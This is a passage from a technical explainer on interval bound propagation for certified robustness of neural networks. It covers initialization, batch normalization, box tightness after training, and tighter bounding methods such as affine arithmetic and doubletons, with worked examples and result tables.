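(√(2π)/n) · √(n/2) = √(π/n)

At a fan-in of 576, each layer shrinks the signal to 0.074 times its previous size, while the box keeps its width. The box therefore widens relative to the signal by a factor of 13.5 per layer. This factor equals the difference gain of Gaussian Kaiming weights, with which the signal stays constant and the box grows.

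The two cases agree because σ cancels. For any Gaussian weights, the box grows by a factor of nσ/√(2π) per layer and the signal by a factor of σ√(n/2). Their ratio is √(n/π), so the box and the signal could both stay constant only with a fan-in of about three.

In a fully connected network, the optimal box shrinks at the same rate as the signal, because a small change in the input passes through the same weights and ReLUs. This is why √(n/π) matches the excess factor of a wide ReLU layer.

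Rescaling the weights also can't help IBP prove anything about an untrained network without biases. Multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number c multiplies every later value and every later bound by c, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x). This doesn't change whether the lower bound on one class's score is above the upper bound on another's. IBP can therefore certify a network with Gaussian Kaiming weights on exactly the same images as a copy rescaled to IBP initialization.

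### Why the width still matters for training

Shi and colleagues set out to make training stable by controlling the width of the box, so the objection doesn't refute them. Mao and colleagues themselves describe their ratio as "orthogonal" to that width. Changing the scale of the weights affects the training loss but not the ratio.

IBP training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss at the worst scores the box allows. Let B be the upper bound on a wrong class's score minus the right one's. If B is the same for all nine wrong classes in a ten-class problem, the loss is

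ln(1 + 9e^B)

At B = 0, the loss is 2.3, which is the loss of a classifier that gives every class the same probability. When B is large, the loss is about B + 2.2, so it rises linearly with the width of the output box.

On CIFAR-10, CNN7 has layers with fan-ins of 27, 576, 576, 1,152, 1,152, 32,768 and 512. The table gives a rough calculation that multiplies the factors for these layers, leaving out biases, normalization and the edges of the image. It assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 and an input radius of 8/255. The middle columns compare the class scores with the input.

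| Initialization | Box width | Signal | Box width relative to signal | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiming, Gaussian | × 5 × 10⁸ | × 1.4 | × 4 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Xavier, uniform (as measured) | × 2 × 10⁶ | × 0.003 | × 6 × 10⁸ | 1 × 10⁵ |
| IBP initialization | × 2 | × 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | × 4 × 10⁸ | 2.4 |

With a starting loss of 30 million, reducing all the weights in one layer by 1% lowers the loss by about 300,000. Switching which class the network prefers for an image changes the loss by roughly 1. The first training steps therefore almost entirely shrink the weights. IBP initialization avoids this phase by starting with a loss close to that of guessing.

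Before 2021, researchers handled this problem mainly with a long warmup, which starts with ordinary training and then gradually raises the input radius from zero to its target. The average box width is proportional to the input radius at initialization, so a small enough radius keeps the loss manageable at first. According to Shi and colleagues, training could easily diverge or get stuck at a useless solution without this stage. They suggest that the warmup partly serves to find better starting weights for training at the full radius, but takes a long time to do so. One earlier method spent 900 of its 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on warmup.

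Their own warmup on CIFAR-10 takes 21 or 81 epochs. During it, they add a penalty whenever the average box width in a layer exceeds the input's by more than a set factor. This penalty has the same aim as the initialization but applies during training. A second penalty balances the influence of active and inactive neurons. Both penalties fade out as the radius approaches its target.

The width penalty has the same weakness as the initialization. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could satisfy the penalty trivially by making all its outputs small. To prevent this, they rely on batch normalization, which fixes the scale of the signal.

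### What batch normalization does to a box

Batch normalization rescales each neuron's output using its mean μ and standard deviation s over a batch of images. In a convolutional layer, all the neurons in a channel share these two numbers. A value h becomes

h′ = a(h − μ)/s + b

where a and b are trainable and normally start at 1 and 0. Shi and colleagues compute μ and s from unperturbed images and apply the same formula to both ends of the interval. The shift leaves the box width unchanged, and the division multiplies it by 1/s at the start of training.

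On the first pass, this removes the effect of the weight scale. Multiplying all of a layer's weights by c multiplies both the box width and s by c, so their ratio stays the same. A bias shifts h and μ equally, so it cancels. The scale now matters only through the tiny constant that implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.

Normalization doesn't stop the relative growth either. It fixes the spread of the signal, so the width of a normalized box measures its looseness relative to the signal. If the normalized values are roughly Gaussian, ReLU leaves them with a variance of ½ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34, and the next layer's outputs have a spread of about σ√(0.34n). Dividing the new box width by this spread gives growth of about 0.68√n per layer, slightly faster than √(n/π). At a fan-in of 576, that is a factor of 16.

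Shi and colleagues derived their initialization for networks without normalization, and they acknowledge that normalization may weaken its effect. They note that IBP initialization leads to values of s below 1, so normalization makes the boxes wider again. To check whether the initialization still helps, they added normalization after every hidden layer and measured the logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's average box width to the input's during early training.

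| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without IBP initialization | 16.29 | 13.08 | 11.90 |
| With IBP initialization | 11.56 | 11.97 | 11.24 |

If these are natural logarithms, IBP initialization makes the last box about 110 times narrower in the first epoch, 3 times narrower in the third and 1.9 times narrower in the fourth.

The large initial difference seems to conflict with the argument that scale has no effect on the first pass, probably because the widths in this table were measured before normalization. Shi and colleagues write these widths with their symbol for a box before normalization, and they have a separate symbol for a normalized box. If so, normalization has removed the scale of every layer except the last one measured.

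The numbers roughly fit if that layer is the hidden fully connected one, which has a fan-in of 32,768. Its difference gain is 45.25 with the default weights and 1 with IBP initialization, which accounts for a difference of 3.8 in the logarithm. The uniform distribution of the default weights in the five earlier layers adds about 0.4. The total of 4.2 is close to the measured 4.73. However, training during the first epoch also changes the widths, so some of the agreement may be coincidence.

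The optimizer also helps explain why the difference fades so quickly. Adam, the usual choice in this field, at first changes each weight by about the learning rate per step, however small the weight is. In the layer with a fan-in of 32,768, IBP initialization gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.0005, a single step can change them by more than six times that amount, so little of their initial scale remains after the first few steps.

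Batch normalization has another benefit that doesn't depend on weight scale. An inactive neuron, whose whole interval lies below zero, adds no width after the ReLU, so IBP training tends to push neurons into this state. Too many inactive neurons leave the network with little capacity. Shi and colleagues found that normalization reduces this tendency because it moves the intervals back towards zero.

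### How much did initialization improve the results?

Shi and colleagues report a verified error of 65.03% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, after 160 epochs. Verified error is the share of test images for which IBP can't prove that the network predicts the right class throughout the box. That was their best run, and the average over five runs was 65.58%. The best earlier result they list for a conventional network was 66.62%, which took 2,000 epochs and about 20 times as much computation.

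This result comes from combining the initialization with full batch normalization and the two warmup penalties. To separate their effects, the table shows the average verified error, in per cent, over five training runs of CNN7 with each of several combinations.

| Configuration | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No batch normalization | 70.18 | 69.43 |
| Normalization after convolutions only | 71.12 | 69.21 |
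| Normalization after every hidden layer | 69.88 | 67.01 |
| Full normalization and IBP initialization | 69.60 | 67.63 |
| Full normalization and both penalties | 69.29 | 66.34 |
| All of these | 68.81 | 65.58 |

Batch normalization made the largest difference in the longer runs, lowering the error by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly all of that reduction came from normalizing the hidden fully connected layer, which earlier networks had left unnormalized. With full normalization and the default weights, plain IBP came within half a point of the 2,000-epoch result, so most of the saving in training time doesn't depend on the new initialization.

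IBP initialization by itself raised the error by 0.6 points in the 160-epoch runs and lowered it by 0.3 points in the 70-epoch runs. When added to the penalties, it lowered the error by 0.8 points in the 160-epoch runs and by 0.5 points in the 70-epoch runs. Both 160-epoch differences are about three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues attribute the worse result partly to the shrinking signal. Early in warmup, the radius is so small that IBP training is close to ordinary training, which suffers when the outputs vary too little. Box width also matters less then. But with the penalties in place, the initialization provides a better starting point. They add that it helps more in deeper networks, where the boxes widen more.

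Shi and colleagues also tried Kaiming initialization in their plain IBP baseline. The verified error was 68.07%, compared with 67.01% for the default Xavier initialization. They see this as support for their theory, because Kaiming has the larger difference gain. But IBP initialization has the lowest gain of the three, 1, and its error under the same conditions was 67.63%, between the other two, so a lower gain didn't consistently reduce the verified error.

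### What recent methods use

IBP initialization has nevertheless become standard. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that all recent works use it and describe it as generally beneficial. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a library and benchmark of training methods, apply it to every method that trains with guaranteed bounds. They use uniform Kaiming weights only for training against attacks, where the loss does not use box bounds.

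The other parts of the 2021 recipe are still used too. The CNN7 that Kaulen and colleagues test has batch normalization before every ReLU, and they use the two penalties during warmup. Researchers still disagree about which images should supply the mean and standard deviation for batch normalization. Some methods use only unperturbed images, while others use attacked images for the IBP bounds. Kaulen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the choice matters much.

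But the implementation can matter. When memory is short, programs often split a batch into parts and add up their gradients before updating the weights. *CTBENCH* found that existing code normalized each part separately, which made the statistics less reliable, and used statistics from the whole batch instead.

In a 2026 automated search over training settings, Kaulen and colleagues found that plain IBP balanced ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy (the share of test images with a proven correct prediction) better with longer warmups than recent work had used. Plain IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has hardly changed, from 34.97% in 2021 to 35.28% in *CTBENCH* and 35.35% in the 2026 search. The two later figures come from stronger verifiers than IBP and from settings tuned on the test images, a practice that Kaulen and colleagues show inflates results.

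Neither of these comparisons measures how much the initialization contributes. Kaulen and colleagues varied the optimizer, the learning rate, the warmup length and the weight of the penalties, but started every network from IBP initialization.

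## What does training do to the excess?

Training on box bounds removes most of the excess. Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with IBP, using radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. Tightness rose with the radius and reached 0.98, so the layer-wise box was about 2% wider than the optimal one. Training the same network against attacks barely changed its tightness.

### Why the IBP loss favours routes that agree

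A two-layer linear network with one input and one output shows how the loss acts on signs (the calculation is not from the paper). As before, P is the total of the positive path products and N that of the negative ones in absolute value. If the input lies within ε of 1, the output at the centre is P − N and the layer-wise radius is (P + N)ε, so IBP's lower bound on the output is

(P − N) − (P + N)ε = P(1 − ε) − N(1 + ε)

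Suppose the correct output is high, so training tries to raise this bound. In ordinary training, ε is zero, and enlarging P helps as much as shrinking N. Training with a box makes ε positive, so enlarging P helps less and shrinking N helps more.

Suppose P starts at 1.2 and N at 1, so the tightness is 0.2/2.2 = 0.09. Suppose also that the two weights on each route have the same size. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives P = 1.2e^((1−ε)T) and N = e^(−(1+ε)T), where T measures the amount of training. The table shows the network when the lower bound reaches 2.

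| ε | T | P | N | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 2.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 2.68 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.23 | 3.02 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 4.08 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

The ratio N/P falls as e^(−2T) for every ε. A larger box raises tightness because the bound takes longer to reach its target, which gives training more time to remove the opposing routes.

Tightness rises because the loss rewards a high score at the centre as well as a narrow box, and only the positive routes raise that score. A penalty on box width alone would shrink every route in this network at the same relative rate and leave tightness unchanged. If ε is larger than 1, even the positive routes lower the bound, and training shrinks the whole network towards zero.

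### What the theorem covers

For linear networks of any depth, Mao and colleagues prove under two assumptions that a small step against the difference between the gradients of the IBP loss and the ordinary loss does not lower tightness (Theorem 3.9).

The first assumption is that every input–output pair has the same tightness. The second concerns sensitivity to small changes in the weights. For one pair, let m* be the absolute value of the summed path products and m† the sum of their absolute values. The relative gradient of each is the length of its gradient divided by its value. The theorem requires the relative gradient of m* to be at most half that of m†, for every pair. (The inequality as printed divides both gradients by m*, but the proof divides the second by m†.)

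The proof also leaves out part of the gradient, because it treats the slope of the loss as fixed even though the slope depends on the weights too.

Two-layer linear networks never satisfy the second assumption. A small change to one weight on a route changes m* and m† by the same amount, apart from the sign, so the two gradients have the same length. Since m† is at least as large as m*, its relative gradient can't exceed that of m*, but the theorem needs it to be at least twice as large. In wide random networks with more layers, a rough estimate also puts the relative gradient of m* far above that of m†, by a factor that grows with layer width. Some deeper networks meet the condition, for example when a small weight feeds several strong routes that cancel exactly, but the theorem doesn't describe training that starts from ordinary random weights.

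The conclusion can still hold when its assumptions fail. In the worked example, tightness rises even though the network has two layers. IBP's advantage there comes entirely from the slope of the loss, which stays steep for longer when the box is large. Experiments are needed to measure how far tightness rises in practice.

### Tightness after five kinds of training

Mao and colleagues compared five methods on one four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, at radii of 2/255 and 8/255.

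- PGD training minimizes the loss on attacked images, which it finds by projected gradient descent, and uses no bounds.
- COLT also trains on attacks, but searches for them inside convex sets that are tighter than boxes, one layer at a time.
- IBP-R trains against attacks and adds a penalty based on IBP bounds, with a very small weight.
- SABR runs IBP on a small box around an attacked image, inside the full input box.
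- IBP training propagates the full input box.

The table gives local tightness, ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, with the accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Accuracy | Certified | Tightness, 8/255 | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
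| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so differences in tuning or verification may explain part of the gap between them and the other rows.

After PGD training at 2/255, the layer-wise box is about 1,000 times too wide. After IBP training, it is about 1.25 times too wide at the same radius and 1.02 times too wide at 8/255. COLT and IBP-R networks still have very loose boxes, but these are roughly 10 to 30 times tighter than those of the PGD networks.

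These values also measure the balance between positive and negative routes. If all inputs have the same radius, the routes whose sign is in the minority for their input-output pair carry (1 − τ)/2 of the total absolute path product. At 2/255, this share is nearly 50% for the PGD network, 41% for SABR and 10% for IBP. At 8/255, it is only about 1% for IBP, so near a typical image almost all the active routes between a pixel and a class score push that score in the same direction.

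### The size of the propagated box

SABR makes it possible to separate two explanations for high tightness, because the target robustness radius, ε, and the radius of the box that IBP propagates, λε, can vary independently. SABR is plain IBP training at λ = 1 and PGD training at λ = 0.

Mao and colleagues trained the three-layer network at many values of ε for each of three values of λ. When they plotted tightness against λε, the three curves nearly coincided, so tightness depends mainly on the size of the box that IBP propagates rather than on ε or λ alone. They found the same on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2.

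In the worked example too, a box with a small radius adds little to the loss, however many routes oppose each other. Mao and colleagues observed this directly in networks trained with IBP at very small radii, which had both low IBP loss at the training radius and low tightness. Their boxes were much wider than the optimal ones, but still too narrow in absolute terms to allow a different prediction.

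Propagating the box through only part of the network also reduces tightness. STAPS, another tested method, uses SABR's small box for the first layers and then attacks the remaining layers from inside the resulting box. The more layers it left to the attack, the looser the network became. The effect was weaker than that of λ because STAPS already starts from SABR's small box.

### Depth and width after training

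At initialization, depth and width both make the bounds looser. After IBP training they have different effects.

Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They recorded the share of training images that IBP could certify, which measures how well a network can fit its training task. This share rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell. Tightness was high in shallow networks, fell to its lowest value at seven layers and rose again in deeper ones.

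They interpret the rise beyond seven layers as a sign of stronger regularization, meaning a stricter limit on the functions the network can learn. With random weights, the bounds loosen by a further factor with every layer, so training has to remove more of the opposing routes in a deeper network before the bounds become useful. Beyond seven layers, the harm from this restriction apparently outweighed the benefit of the extra capacity, which fits the popularity of the seven-layer CNN7.

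Increasing the width of CNN7 from half to 16 times the standard produced no such turning point. Certified accuracy on the training set kept rising, by less each time, while tightness fell gradually.

A fully connected ReLU network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, shows how far training can undo the effect of width.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Accuracy (%) | Certified (%) | Tightness |
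|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.70 | 67.71 | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42 | 73.77 | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31 | 79.89 | 0.803 |

With random Gaussian weights, the formula for ReLU networks gives an excess factor of about 34,000 at width 100 and about 2 million at width 400. After training, the factors are 1.15 and 1.25. The wider network's bounds are still looser, but by 8% instead of a factor of about 60, and it certifies 12 percentage points more of the images.

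In convolutional networks, which are already much wider, the gains on test images are smaller. Doubling the width of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 raised certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP, from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. With IBP at 8/255, the paper reports a drop from 34.17% to 33.98%, although it states that width improved certified accuracy in every setting.

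### Why boxes need wide layers

Mao and colleagues explain the benefit of width with Theorem 3.10, which concerns a linear bottleneck. Images with d pixel values often vary in far fewer than d independent directions. If all the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace, a layer of k neurons can encode each point's position in that subspace, and a second layer can reconstruct all d values exactly. However, these two layers widen a box considerably.

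The theorem assumes a random subspace with k much smaller than d. If every input has radius ε, the average radii given earlier for this theorem follow in three steps:

1. The weights into each hidden neuron form a random vector of length 1. Its d absolute values add up to about √(2d/π), so each hidden radius is about √(2d/π)ε.
2. Each output adds up k hidden radii, multiplied by absolute weights that average about √(2/(πd)). The layer-wise radius is therefore about (2/π)kε, or 0.64kε.
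3. Together, the two layers project every input onto the subspace. Each row of this projection matrix has a length of about √(k/d), so its absolute values add up to about √(2d/π) · √(k/d) = √(2k/π). The optimal radius is about 0.8√k ε.

For k = 50, the layer-wise radius is about 32ε and the optimal radius about 5.6ε. In simulations, the factor of 0.64 was already stable at d = 100.

The network returns every data point unchanged, but even the optimal box is wider than the input box. The input box extends outside the subspace, and its projection onto the subspace lies at an angle to the axes, like the rotated square.

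Additional hidden neurons can remove the loss. With d hidden neurons, the first layer could compute the whole projection and the second could copy it, which would reduce the layer-wise radius from 32ε to 5.6ε. If the network doesn't have to project, both layers can be the identity and the box doesn't grow. Mao and colleagues conclude that passing boxes through without loss takes d neurons, although k are enough for points.

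A wider network therefore has more excess before training and less after it. In a random network, each added neuron is another path with a random sign. Training can use the added neurons to keep quantities apart, so that later layers don't have to separate them by subtraction.

The theorem supports this explanation only indirectly. It describes random subspaces and exact reconstruction, whereas a classifier can discard most of what distinguishes one image from another. Training might also produce a narrow layer that widens boxes very little. For example, a layer that keeps k of the pixels and ignores the rest doesn't widen boxes at all.

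### What tightness costs

Mao and colleagues conclude that high tightness lowers ordinary accuracy and is not generally necessary for robustness. Their comparison of five methods supports the claim about accuracy, since tighter methods were always less accurate at both radii. Another reason to expect lower accuracy is that fully connected networks with exact bounds can represent only monotone functions.

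Some of the lost accuracy comes from resisting larger attacks rather than from tightness. PGD training at 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, although tightness stayed below 0.01. Replacing PGD with IBP at 8/255 lowered it by another 27.1 points, which is the most that training on box bounds can account for.

Whether robustness needs tight boxes depends on the radius. At 2/255, the IBP-R network has a tightness of only 0.033 and a certified accuracy of 62.0%, compared with 51.3% for the much tighter IBP network. In a CNN7 experiment at the same radius that varied only λ in SABR, ordinary and certified accuracy both rose as λ fell from 1 to about 0.4, where tightness dropped below 0.5. Certified accuracy did not improve further at smaller λ.

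At 8/255, by contrast, the two networks with the highest certified accuracy, 31.2% and 31.0%, have tightness of 0.950 and 0.977. The looser COLT and IBP-R networks are three to four points behind. The three-layer network showed a similar change with radius. IBP-based training reduced its accuracy, which lowered its certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), but from 0.01 (about 2.6/255) the gain in tightness more than made up for the loss. The results therefore show that loose boxes are compatible with strong guarantees at small radii, but they don't establish this for large radii.

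Mao and colleagues certified their networks with MN-BaB, which uses much tighter bounds than IBP and splits hard cases into easier ones. At a tightness of 0.033, the IBP box is about 30 times too wide, so IBP alone would probably certify few images. Networks with such loose IBP bounds need a stronger verifier, which takes far more computation per image.

Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023), in *Adaptive Certified Training*, compared training methods using IBP as the only verifier and measured the average radius up to which it could certify each test image. After they tuned how much ordinary loss to mix in, plain IBP training gave about the same combination of accuracy and certified radius as SABR. Part of SABR's advantage in other comparisons may therefore come from tuning and from stronger verifiers that can certify networks with looser box bounds.

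Nurlanov and colleagues' method propagates a different box for each training image, with the largest radius that IBP can currently certify for it. At 75% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, this raised the average certified radius from 9% to 18% of the maximum they considered. They attribute the gain to less over-regularization. That fits the finding that the propagated box controls tightness, since images near a decision boundary get small boxes.

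### Certified training in 2026

The tightness measurements above cover methods from 2023 and earlier, but recent methods still combine attacks with IBP bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes IBP as the method of choice for training bounds, with tighter bounds preferred for complete verifiers.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains a teacher network against attacks. A second network then learns to give the teacher's answers even on attacked images, while an IBP loss makes it easier to certify. The paper reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks, and up to 5.40 percentage points more than when the second network copies the teacher's internal features. A number α sets the balance between the two losses, from α = 0, where the loss uses no boxes,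 to α = 1, where only the IBP loss is left.

Nearly all of these methods have such a setting, so a single pair of accuracies is weak evidence of which method is better. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts, the sets of results in which neither ordinary nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. Their automated search often found better results than the original papers reported.

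No method was best everywhere. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP, which minimizes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the loss on attacked images, gave stronger guarantees. Recent progress was also smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger radii.

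## How can bounds keep the cancellation?

To keep the cancellation, a method has to multiply the matrices before taking absolute values, but ReLUs separate the matrices. The method can merge affine maps that have no ReLU between them, or it can carry the signs through the ReLUs approximately.

### Merging neighbouring affine maps

Once training has fixed its statistics, batch normalization multiplies each neuron's value by one constant and adds another. A program can therefore fold it into the weights of the convolution before it. Folding saves computation but doesn't narrow the box, because each normalized value depends on a single neuron and so no terms can cancel. If D is the diagonal matrix of multipliers, |DW| equals |D||W|.

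Merging can narrow the bounds at the last layer. Certification depends on the differences between class scores, and taking a difference is an affine map with weights 1 and −1. It brings in mixed signs even if all the weights before it are positive. Suppose the last hidden layer has h₁ in [1, 3] and h₂ in [0, 2], and the scores are

right class: s₁ = 2h₁ + h₂

wrong class: s₂ = h₁ + h₂

IBP gives s₁, the right class's score, the interval [2, 8] and s₂, the wrong class's score, the interval [1, 5]. The proof fails because the lower bound on s₁ is below the upper bound on s₂. The first bound uses h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, while the second uses h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. Subtracting the expressions before bounding them gives s₁ − s₂ = h₁, which is at least 1, so the right class always has the higher score.

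Gowal and colleagues use this merged form. If c is the vector that subtracts one score from another, W is the last weight matrix and r holds the radii of the last hidden box, the radius of the difference is |cᵀW|r instead of |cᵀ||W|r. Bounding the nine differences needed for a ten-class problem takes about as much computation as bounding the ten scores.

The table shows how merging affects training. It gives the median verified error over ten runs, in per cent, for networks trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 with and without merging. The softplus loss penalizes each score difference separately.

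| Network | Softplus, separate | Softplus, merged | Cross-entropy, separate | Cross-entropy, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.09 | 26.21 | 25.67 | 24.94 |
| Medium | 20.24 | 19.96 | 18.10 | 18.02 |
| Large | 18.32 | 18.03 | 16.39 | 16.33 |

Gowal and colleagues call the improvement small but consistent. With cross-entropy, it is 0.73 points for the small network and only 0.06 for the large one. For the large network, the middle half of the runs trained without merging spans 1.4 points. They suggest that larger networks can adapt their weights to make the bounds tight without merging. All these errors were computed with merged bounds at test time, so the table does not show any benefit of merging for verifying a trained network.

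### Linear expressions in the inputs

A method can keep the cancellation between all affine layers by storing each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs instead of an interval. Krukowski and colleagues adapt two older techniques of this kind to neural networks. The simpler one, affine arithmetic, represents every uncertain input as its centre plus its radius times a variable between −1 and 1.

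In the small network from the earlier sections, x₁ lies in [0, 2] and x₂ in [1, 5], so x₁ = 1 + t₁ and x₂ = 3 + 2t₂. The first layer then gives

y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 2t₁ − 2t₂

y₂ = −x₁ + 3x₂ = 8 − t₁ + 6t₂

Without a ReLU, the next layer's first output is z₁ = y₁ + y₂ = 8 + t₁ + 4t₂. Its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, 1 + 4 = 5, which is optimal. IBP gives 11.

The same holds at any depth. Each affine layer multiplies the coefficients by its signed weights, and the method takes absolute values only to compute an interval. After L linear layers, the coefficients are the entries of W_L ⋯ W₁ times the input radii, as in the optimal formula.

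The other technique uses doubletons, sets of the form x + Cr + Qq, where r and q each range over a box. The term Cr represents the linear dependence on the inputs, and Qq represents the errors added by nonlinear steps. Krukowski and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that doubletons are exact on affine maps. A layer with matrix L turns C into LC and Q into LQ, without taking absolute values.

### What a ReLU costs

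A ReLU causes no error if an expression's interval lies entirely above or entirely below zero. If the interval straddles zero, the result has a kink that no linear expression can match. Affine arithmetic then approximates the result with a straight line and adds a new variable to cover the error.

Suppose the expression has centre a₀, radius S and maximum M = a₀ + S. Krukowski and colleagues proceed as follows, with a number p between 0 and 1 that sets the slope:

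1. Draw a line that is 0 at the expression's minimum and pM at its maximum. Its slope is pM/(2S).
2. Find the range of the ReLU minus the line. The difference is largest at the maximum, where it is M(1 − p), and smallest at the kink.
3. Add the midpoint of this range to the line, and add a new variable between −1 and 1 multiplied by half the range's length.

In the example, y₁ lies in [−4, 4], so its ReLU needs this treatment. With p = 1, the line is ½y₁ + 2 and the ReLU lies between 0 and 2 below it. The result is

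ReLU(y₁) = ½y₁ + 1 + t₃ = 1 + t₁ − t₂ + t₃

Krukowski and colleagues found experimentally that setting p to the interval's upper end divided by its length works well. Here that gives p = ½. With p = 0, the line is flat and the result is the IBP interval [0, 4], which doesn't track how the output depends on the inputs. The table compares these choices for z₁ = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) and z₂ = ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(y₂). The worked numbers are not from the paper.

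| Quantity | True range | IBP | Affine, p = ½ | Affine, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(y₁) | [0, 4] | [0, 4] | [−1, 4] | [−2, 4] |
| z₁ | [3, 15] | [1, 19] | [2, 17] | [3, 15] |
| z₂ | [−15, 3] | [−15, 3] | [−16, 3] | [−17, 3] |

For z₁, where routes oppose each other, keeping the signs reduces the interval's width from 18 to as little as 12. For z₂, all routes from each input agree, so IBP adds no extra width, while affine arithmetic gives a wider interval because of its error at the ReLU. A steeper line keeps more of the dependence on the inputs but lets the interval for ReLU(y₁) extend further below zero, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Neither method is always tighter, but both are valid, so a program can compute both and keep the tighter bound at each end.

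Later affine layers treat t₃ like any other variable, so its contributions can still cancel each other. The loss comes from treating t₃ as independent of t₁ and t₂, even though they determine it.

Affine arithmetic gains one variable for every neuron whose interval straddles zero. Doubletons avoid this growth by enclosing all the accumulated errors in a new box after each ReLU, usually in a rotated coordinate system that fits them better. Krukowski and colleagues stress that the program must multiply the coordinate-change matrices together before applying them to the error intervals.

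### Measurements on trained networks

Krukowski and colleagues tested affine arithmetic on the small, medium and large convolutional networks of Gowal and colleagues, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They tested doubletons only on smaller networks, because the larger ones required too much computation. They also used a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons, which classifies 8×8 digit images. They trained each kind of network both in the ordinary way and with IBP, at radii from 0.0001 to 0.1. Their implementation also encloses rounding errors.

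Most of the test points were blends of two images from different classes, chosen to lie close to the decision boundary. The experiment bounded the network's class probabilities over a box around each point and recorded the widest of the resulting intervals. For comparison, it ran the network on 1,000 random points in the box and took the smallest box containing the outputs.

Affine arithmetic and doubletons gave intervals of almost identical width, much narrower than IBP's, wherever Krukowski and colleagues could run both techniques. On the medium and large MNIST networks, affine arithmetic came close to the sampled range, while IBP often gave intervals of width 1, the full range of a probability. The gap was largest after ordinary training and shrank as the IBP training radius increased, as expected if IBP training removes most of the opposing routes. The pattern was the same for images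 with half their pixels set to zero.

The paper plots these widths on logarithmic scales without tabulating them. A probability interval can't be wider than 1, so the plots understate how loose IBP is once its intervals reach that width. The sampled range is also narrower than the true one, because 1,000 random points in a box with hundreds or thousands of dimensions will usually miss the extreme outputs. Affine arithmetic may therefore be closer to optimal than it looks in the plots.

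Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic because it is orders of magnitude faster than doubletons on large networks, though they give no table of running times. The computation doubletons require grows with the cube of the largest hidden layer's size. Even the small convolutional network has a layer of about 4,600 neurons on CIFAR-10, and 4,600³ is about 10¹¹. They found doubletons unacceptably slow for that network on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

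### Bounds that hold only on average

Alsubaihi and colleagues avoid the extra variables by replacing each ReLU with their fixed matrix M, which switches off only the neurons whose upper bound is negative. For a first affine layer A₁ and a second one with a single output and weights a₂, the radius of their interval is

|a₂ᵀMA₁| ε

summed over the inputs. For deeper networks, they extend the product layer by layer.

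But the method treats a neuron whose interval straddles zero as always on, which can make the bounds wrong. Take h₁ = x, h₂ = −x and y = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂), with x in [−1, 1]. Both hidden neurons have an upper bound of 1, so M is the identity and the radius is |1 − 1| = 0. The method therefore gives y = 0 for every x, but y = |x|, which reaches 1. IBP gives the interval [0, 2], which is loose but valid.

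Alsubaihi and colleagues prove that, over random networks, their average lower bound is at or below the average true minimum and their average upper bound is at or above the average true maximum. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights, many inputs and a condition on how far the true extremes lie from typical outputs. It doesn't guarantee that the bounds hold for any single network. They also warn that for other weights the interval can be much worse than IBP's. For example, for ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], their interval is [−1, 1] and IBP's is [0, 1].

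Their intervals were more than a million times narrower than IBP's on random fully connected networks with ten layers of 500 neurons. For a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, they also compared their intervals with exact ranges from a mixed-integer solver on 100 images.

| Input radius | IBP width ÷ their width | Average share of true range covered | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.4 | 100% | 100% |
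| 0.02 | 15.3 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 14.6 | 97% | 63.5% |

At a radius of 0.03, the interval missed more than a third of the true range in the worst case, so it can't serve as a certificate. Alsubaihi and colleagues also trained networks with the intervals and reported a better balance of accuracy and robustness than with IBP. They measured robustness with attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that the networks are easier to certify.

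### Operations and memory

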